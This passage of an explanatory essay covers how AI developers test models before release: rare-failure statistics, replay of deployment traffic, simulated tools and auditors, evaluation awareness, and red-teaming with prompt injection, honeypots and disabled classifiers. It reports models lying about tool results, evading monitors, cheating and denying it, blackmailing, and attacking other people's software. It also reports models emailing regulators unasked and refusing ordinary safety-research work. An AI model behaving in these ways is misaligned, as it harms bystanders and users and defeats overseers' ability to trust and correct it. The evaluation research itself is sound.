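That second result gives some reason to think a test built around one model can be used on another. But both systems drove in the same traffic, and the researchers knew from driving data how likely each manoeuvre was. A red team that devises a prompt usually doesn't know how often users would send it, so it can't calculate the weight.

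Making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more informative. When Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding cars differently, the crash rate in the test rose considerably, but the resulting estimate of the real crash rate was too low. Weights also don't help when a test produces no failures to apply them to. The upper limit then depends again on c, the largest weight any situation could have.

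### Measuring rare failures in AI models

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* applied importance sampling to AI agents in 2018. The finished agents failed too rarely for random testing to reveal their weaknesses easily, so the researchers trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, less capable versions and used it to choose difficult starting conditions. With this method, it typically took 5 attempts to find a crash in a simulated car, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 attempts to find a fall in a simulated humanoid, compared with 110,000. The researchers reported median speedups of 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid.

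They saved much less when estimating the failure rate itself. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 trials for the car, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. The saving was smaller because estimating the rate requires covering every weakness, while knowing one is enough to find a failure.

The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, and the researchers acknowledge that the method isn't enough if this is false. The assumption is reasonable for versions of one agent in one simulated world, but much less safe for a predecessor and a candidate separated by a capability jump.

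More recent methods for language models study the candidate directly, which avoids this assumption but requires others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extracts information from trials that the model passes. A model's answers vary when someone repeats a question, so a question that has only received safe answers may still have a 1% chance of a dangerous one. The researchers measure this chance for every question in a small test set, then use the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme value statistics. If p is the worst question's chance of a dangerous answer, then −log(−log p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions.

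Forecasts based on 900 questions estimated the risk across 90,000 questions, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts for the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

This method goes beyond the rule of three, which treats every pass as equally reassuring, but it assumes that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment questions resemble the test questions, and they checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. If the candidate has a flaw that none of the test questions touches, the ten riskiest questions won't reveal it.

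Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) return to importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, collect answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They can calculate these weights exactly because both versions assign a probability to every answer. On small open models, they matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

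The unsafe version must be able to give every answer the original could give. The researchers ensure this by blending in some of the original's probabilities at each step of an answer, much as a tester might mix real traffic into an adversarial test. This makes c finite but not necessarily small. If the original contributes half of the probability at each step, the guarantee for a 100-step answer has a c of 2¹⁰⁰, which makes it useless. The main evidence for the method is its agreement with ordinary sampling, which the researchers could check only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 samples.

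Their results show that a single pass proves little. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one. Rewording a request could also change the risk greatly, even with no attempt to trick the model. For one question, rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

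This kind of importance sampling needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers generate random prompts, keep the ones that produce the worst behaviour, explore variations on those, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of the variations on those reach the second, and a tenth of the next batch reach the third, the overall probability of reaching the third level is one in 1,000. The researchers used this method to estimate the probability of severe behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

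Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long answers and, in the open models, endless repetition. Their method requires behaviours that come in degrees, as both of these do. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* ruled out this type of method for its agents because they either fell or didn't, and covert sabotage by a language model may not come in visible degrees either. Eshra and colleagues also caution that their probabilities apply to their own artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

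### Failures that would never happen in use

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a failure in the test predicts failures in deployment. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the vehicle crashed about once in 310 drives during the test, but about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic. Anyone who took the first figure as the real crash rate would have rejected the vehicle. Jones and colleagues point out that a search optimised to find bad behaviour in language models can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. If all the failures are on adversarial cases, the failure rate in deployment could be zero.

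Because of this mistake, the developer might delay a useful model, train it to refuse harmless requests, or work on a rare fault while a common one goes unfixed.

How much to discount a failure depends partly on who chooses the situations the model faces. When nobody is trying to cause harm, a failure on a prompt that users send once in a billion conversations may not matter much. But an attacker can search for that prompt and send it as often as they like, so its rarity in past traffic is no reassurance.

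What a test result proves also depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is whether the model has a dangerous ability, one success proves that it does, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues, however artificial the task was. If the question is how the model tends to behave, a failure in a contrived situation disproves the claim that the model would never behave that way, but not the claim that it would do so very rarely.

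### When trials or copies fail together

The rule of three requires independent trials, but a red team's trials often aren't. Suppose the team writes 30 scenarios and tries 100 variants of each. If all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, the 3,000 trials contain only as much information as 30, and the limit on p_T is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

In practice the variants will be similar but not identical. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. Even with a k of 50, the limit on p_D is about 0.04%, or roughly 4,200 failures in 10 million uses, compared with 200 if all the trials were independent.

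Angell and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, which suggests that variants are sometimes less alike than they look and would therefore be more informative. But failures tend to cluster in particular kinds of input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this by learning where a model's failures are concentrated and sampling mostly from there. For models that are wrong between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, it estimates the error rate with a relative standard error of about 1%. But if a red team misses the inputs where failures cluster, a clean result is misleading.

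Sometimes every trial in a test shares the same condition. For example, a model might work perfectly on 99 days out of 100 but fail at everything on the remaining day because an outside service it relies on is down. If testers run all 3,000 trials on one day, they have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

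Shared conditions also matter in deployment, because a limit on p_D restricts the average number of failures but not their timing. If people use this model 100,000 times a day, it will typically go for months without a problem and then fail 100,000 times in one day. Copies of a model are especially prone to failing together because they have identical weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably do the same to others that receive it. A hospital whose staff can correct an occasional error may be unable to cope when every copy fails at once.

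Backups are less useful for the same reason. If three independent safeguards each miss one failure in 1,000, all three will miss the same failure once in a billion. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same failure about once in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and guard against it by building backups to different designs. A developer that uses a model to monitor copies of itself would have to test the monitor and the monitored model together, because their separate pass rates don't measure how often both fail on the same case.

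## How can a deployment be simulated before release?

Testers can take realistic situations for a candidate model from old logs or invent them. Logs supply real situations in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, but only the kinds that people brought to an earlier model. Invented environments can include jobs that nobody has yet given to an AI, but their designers have to make them convincing and can't use them to estimate how often such situations would arise in real use.

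### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues take a random sample of messages that ChatGPT users sent to the predecessor. They cut off each conversation right after the sampled message and have the candidate write the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer, and followed up with a question about a deduction. GPT-5.4 would receive both questions and GPT-5.2's answer, then write its own reply to the second question.

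An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any they find to their list. They then finalise grading instructions for every kind on the list and have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for real use. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the researchers expect 20 in 100,000 after release. Once the candidate is in use, they run the same grader on real traffic to measure the forecast's error.

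They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out some traffic, including business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results mostly describe ordinary consumer chat. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as whether the model falsely claims to have finished a task.

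### How accurate were the forecasts?

It is easiest to forecast whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers could compare replay with the hard prompts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set for nine kinds of harmful content. When the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between one model and the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Replay's one wrong forecast was that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2, when the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

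Replay had no such advantage when the changes were smaller. In the remaining 14 cases, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts were right 9 times.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. This is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but a developer who needs to know that a fault's rate is below a strict limit would have to leave a wide margin.

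Instead of running a simulation, a forecaster could assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rate more accurately than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it did no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours the assumption of no change. Replay was closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other nine. So the simulation helps most when the new model behaves differently, which is when a developer needs it.

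Replay closely predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The forecast was 198 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 207. GPT-5.2's rate was 65, so using it as the forecast would have underestimated the real figure by a factor of about three.

Replay did worst on calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. But calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find new faults. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment, their automated audit detected it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is one success on a fairly common fault, and the researchers describe it as limited evidence of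 how sensitive the audit is.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. The model and the users were the same as in real traffic, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed it. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

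The evidence that replay predicts rates better than the hard prompts is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before the team had looked at the results. Replay's advantage was not statistically significant with the March forecasts (p = 0.13). It was barely significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but by then the team had corrected some errors after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

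### Does the model take the replay for a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, so Williams and colleagues checked how often GPT-5.2 did so. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. According to OpenAI, the copy judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones to be tests. It judged between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from traditional tests to be tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

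*Metagaming* is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work. GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% of real conversations and up to 76% of the time in some traditional tests. On every measure, the rate in replayed traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

Suspicion of being tested can be rare and still occur at moments that matter. A comment on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed, which is also when a model might cut corners.

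The check has another gap, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a much more capable candidate might notice the change of style.

### Imitating the tools

Testers can replay a chat using only text, but they can't replay the work of an *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a job, this way because a single job may involve hundreds of steps such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. The files and websites will have changed by the time of the test. If the testers connected the candidate to live systems, it could leak data or delete something important, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

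Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. When the candidate calls a tool to list files, the second model writes a plausible list. When the candidate tries to send a message, the second model writes a confirmation, but no message is sent.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was the candidate model and GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

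The researchers then gave the imitator more to work with:

- a record of the original job, so that it could return the same result when the candidate took the same step;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need outside systems;
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

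With all of these, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The record of the original job also helped the imitator reproduce real faults, such as a service going down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own jobs in this way, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which gave OpenAI a forecast of how the new model would behave when its own staff used it.

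GPT-5.4 couldn't spot its own imitations, but a stronger model might, so the 49.5% is a little less impressive than it looks.

### Inventing the environment

The main tool for building artificial environments is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. A person writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. A model called the *auditor* turns this into a scene by writing the tested model's background instructions, playing the people it talks to, and making up the results of its tool use. After several exchanges, a third model reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour. If the tested model refuses to take part or remarks that the scene looks like a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

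In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used a modified form of simulated deployment to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. They studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, communicates with Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and instructions so that the model would appear to be running in an internal version of Claude Code.

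In one kind of scenario, the assistant has to write training data that will make a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself. The team varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the assistant was the model to be changed, and whether a user was present or the assistant worked alone. They changed one of these at a time so they could see which affected the assistant's behaviour.

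Tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, mainly because they objected to the purpose of the research. For instance, both sometimes argued that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Overall, it made no difference whether the model to be changed was the assistant or another model. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests when a researcher asked for help formatting this study's scenario descriptions, declining to assist with research involving deception.

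Refusals are a finding, but they also limit the test, because a model that won't start a task can't sabotage it. The auditor may find a version of the task that the model accepts by retrying, but the results then cover only the accepted versions, and nobody knows how common those would be in a real company.

The auditor could also distort a scenario. In some versions, its instructions told it to get the model to sabotage the work. It then sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to do pupils' homework instead of teaching them, which some of the tested models refused. The team had to remove the pressure towards sabotage from the instructions to get a fair comparison.

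Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They first counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning.

They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. For everyday coding tasks, taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code, the simulation was nearly indistinguishable from real use. The best model, the early Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time. The models could tell that the sabotage scenarios were tests, and they often cited the high stakes. So a convincing setting is not enough if the task itself looks like something only a tester would set.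 Souly and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use, because the model would then behave similarly in both.

The lack of sabotage is reassuring about these four models in these scenarios. But as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, the testers would have seen the same result from a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

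### Making invented scenes more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's scenes harder to recognise as tests. They showed each model a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often the model chose the Petri transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

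The first technique, *critique refinement*, uses extra computing power on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts a move, and a copy of the model under test explains what would make it read more like real use. The auditor then rewrites the move, and the copy picks the more convincing version. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this and were then compared to choose one.

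| Model under test | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second technique, *DISH*, tests coding agents by running the model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, and intercepting the messages going in and out, so the model sees genuine instructions and tool descriptions. In coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the two techniques raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

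Despite these improvements, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real transcript more than nine times in ten, even with critique refinement. Part of the reason is that many Petri scenarios are dramatic, so the researchers also tried recreating 50 ordinary coding sessions from the user's first message. In those sessions, neither technique on its own reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to parity on everyday tasks with older models. The two teams used different software and different real transcripts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with newer models being better at spotting a simulation.

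More realistic scenes also changed the results, making GPT-5.5 look better and Sonnet 4.6 look worse. In ordinary Petri scenes, GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when the auditor gave it proof of wrongdoing, bluntly ordered it to drop the matter, and left it nobody to turn to. The realistic scenes didn't combine these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work for a believable employer.

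Making an audit more realistic can pull it away from its original instruction, because the most realistic next step is often one in which nothing dangerous happens. With critique refinement, the auditor followed its instruction less closely, and its score for this in audits of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The technique also lets a copy of the model under test help design the test. The researchers saw no sign of a model exploiting this, but they didn't test for it. A developer would have more reason to worry about it with a model whose abilities had just jumped.

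### What a jump does to replay

Replay relies on users bringing the candidate much the same tasks they brought its predecessor. The best evidence that replay can still be useful when those tasks change somewhat comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. So conversations from the time of much weaker models still gave a rough idea of how the new ones would behave.

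Both cases involved chat, however, and the researchers were looking for familiar kinds of misbehaviour. They say agents would need a separate check. If a candidate can run a company's network for a week without help, the old logs won't contain that job, because nobody would have given it to the predecessor. The logs also lack requests that users had learned not to make. A programmer who knows that the old model loses track of large projects will request one function at a time, so the replay will test the candidate on single functions. Williams and colleagues accept that if a model's new capabilities create rare dangers that old conversations don't bring out, even sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily won't be enough.

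Another assumption is that simulating one more turn is enough. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is plausible for chat, where most of the tracked faults fit into a single reply. One turn is also less restrictive for agents than it sounds, because it can include hundreds of tool calls. But the candidate always continues a conversation its predecessor had, so it never faces the results of its own decisions in earlier turns. The test would therefore miss a model that gained a user's trust over several days before misusing it.

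An incident at the AI Security Institute shows that a model can behave very differently in a long task than in a short answer. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the test up to that point and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools for up to 50 turns.

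With enough of this information in the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run the team observed, even with all 16 additions. This suggests that testers shouldn't infer a model's behavior over a long job from its responses in a short exchange. It doesn't refute the single-turn method, because that method replays user messages rather than asking the model directly about its behavior.

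Longer jobs also give a model more chances to fail. If a model misbehaves in one step out of 100,000, and each step is independent, about one in 10,000 jobs of 10 steps will go wrong, compared with about one in 20 jobs of 5,000 steps. The candidate could therefore match its predecessor's failure rate per step and still be far more likely to do something harmful during a job, if its jobs are longer.

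Failures also have to be common enough for replay to measure them. In its experiments, OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. More computing power would lower this limit by letting testers replay more conversations, but ruling out very rare failures takes a great many trials without a failure. The limit matters more after a capability jump, because a single failure by a more capable model can do more damage.

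Replay also depends on the grader recognising misbehaviour, and for deception that often means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it considers a significant step up in hacking ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

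The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The evidence for evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so there is no particular reason to think it was hiding anything in the simulation. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. Still, some of the fall in flags could be because the graders were able to see less, and the number of flags alone doesn't show how much.

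Imitated tools are likely to become less convincing too. Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original job is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path from its predecessor. The near-perfect realism score came from an ordinary upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. A candidate with a much better way of doing the job would quickly depart from the record, and the imitator would have to invent most of the tool responses.

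### What a jump does to invented environments

The main advantage of invented environments after a capability jump is that they don't depend on past user traffic. Testers can give a candidate model a week-long network job before any customer does. But they have to guess which new jobs and opportunities to misbehave will matter.

The greater difficulty is that the scenes become less convincing as the model under test gets better. In a side experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, on three Anthropic models of different ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rated ordinary Petri transcripts as more realistic than real ones 66% of the time. The figure was 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Critique refinement raised all three figures, but Opus 4.7's reached only 11%.

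An auditor that is weaker than the candidate also has trouble simulating the environment accurately. Suppose the candidate finds a new kind of flaw in an imaginary server and tries to exploit it. The auditor has to decide whether the attack works, but may not understand it. If it wrongly reports a failure, the testers will underestimate what the candidate can do, and the candidate may realise that the server isn't real. Running the commands on a real, isolated computer would show whether the attack works, but the testers would then have to rely on the isolation to contain the candidate.

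The institute had trouble making its simulation realistic when it re-created the July incident. It started from the real transcript, used its own version of Petri to imitate the tools, and tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra's results out of this part of the study because the model was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the conclusions.

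## How is a red-team test made harder than the real setting?

A red team can bring out a model's rare faults in several ways. These methods represent different real dangers and can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely to break a restriction than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when AISI tested both models, Astra was several times more likely than Sol to attack software it had no permission to touch.

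### Searching for the worst inputs

The most direct way to make the test harder is to search for the inputs that make the model behave worst. This simulates users who want help doing harm and reword a request until something works. It also simulates *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

Real attackers can keep trying, so red teams do too. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. OpenAI reports a test of Astra with 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. A success shows that a patient attacker could get past the model, though perhaps not past the other safeguards around it. The test doesn't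 measure how often people will attempt such attacks.

Testing one message at a time misses faults that develop over a conversation. Anthropic criticised current safety tests for this in a paper published on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people.

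Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and adapt to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. A conversation with ten replies gives the model more chances to fail than a single reply does, so testers can't compare the failure rate per conversation with a rate per reply in ordinary traffic.

A model could pass many of these tests by refusing everything, so Anthropic also wants testers to count needless refusals. For example, a model should refuse to carry out a cyberattack but still explain how to defend against one.

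### Setting a goal against an instruction

An AI agent usually has a job to finish, and eventually a rule or a person will get in its way. The risk is that the agent will put finishing the job ahead of the rule or person. Red teams intensify this conflict by raising the stakes or removing the permitted ways to finish.

Even mild conflicts produce failures. AISI counts a model as cheating if it pursues a task's goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. It found that every model it tested for this tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking tests.

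OpenAI ran a similar test in simulated office work. Each run began just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI thinks its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. But this kind of failure probably carries over to deployment, because such barriers are common in real offices.

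The best-known experiment with a severe conflict is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several companies in simulated firms. In one scenario, the model managed a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

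The researchers deliberately made the scenario severe. They closed off milder options, so the model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, and they put the compromising information where the model was sure to see it. Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way, according to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The 96% rate disproves the claim that training had made these models unwilling to blackmail anyone, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will blackmail someone at work.

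The models may have recognised an obvious fiction and played along. To check this, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it said the situation was a test.

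The comparison isn't conclusive, because the runs were grouped by whether the model described the scenario as real, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that an artificial scenario can make a test easier to pass. Adding drama to provoke a failure may also make the model more likely to behave well.

### Leaving an opportunity open

Companies leave passwords in shared files, give programs wider access than they need and forget to check logs. Red teams reproduce these lapses by planting a *honeypot*, something valuable that the model could take without permission and apparently unnoticed. They can make the honeypot more tempting by giving the model a job that is hard to do honestly.

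OpenAI's honeypot test used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers put a second hidden text in a nearby system outside the assignment. Retrieving it was about as hard as one of the easier exercises, so the forbidden route was easier than the permitted one. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

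OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar honeypots but does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Sol's result shows that the danger went beyond a single accident. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI points out that the test covers only two planted systems in unusually difficult exercises.

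Before Astra's public release, AISI ran a test that made the model look much worse. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated everything using Petri, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

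The testers looked for *supply-chain attacks*, which put malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

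Skill may explain part of the difference between the models. Completing such an attack is hard, so a less capable model could be just as willing to try and still score zero. Skill is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI also found a higher rate of unauthorised activity overall. But a developer comparing a candidate with its predecessor should count attempts separately from successes, since a capability jump could otherwise look like a change in propensity.

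The failure rate also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's full account, gives a lower figure of 60 failures in 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the model failed in 2 of 500 runs. So most of the failures depended on an ambiguity about permission, which a company could remove before giving the model a similar job. A rate of 2 in 500 would still be alarming for attacks on other people's software.

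Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The problem is realistic because companies do leave agents running with nobody there to answer.

AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act against real targets. However, according to OpenAI's system card, models in earlier incidents wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they acted out of scope.

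These results are consistent with OpenAI's. A model may have learned to leave planted systems alone and still fail on a long, difficult task with unclear limits, where it has room to interpret its instructions broadly. A developer who had used only the honeypot test would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Taking safeguards away

Many products include *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. AISI switched off Astra's hacking classifiers because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure. The test therefore represents situations where the safeguards fail or are absent, such as when a user gets around them, someone steals the model's weights, or the developer's staff work with an unprotected version.

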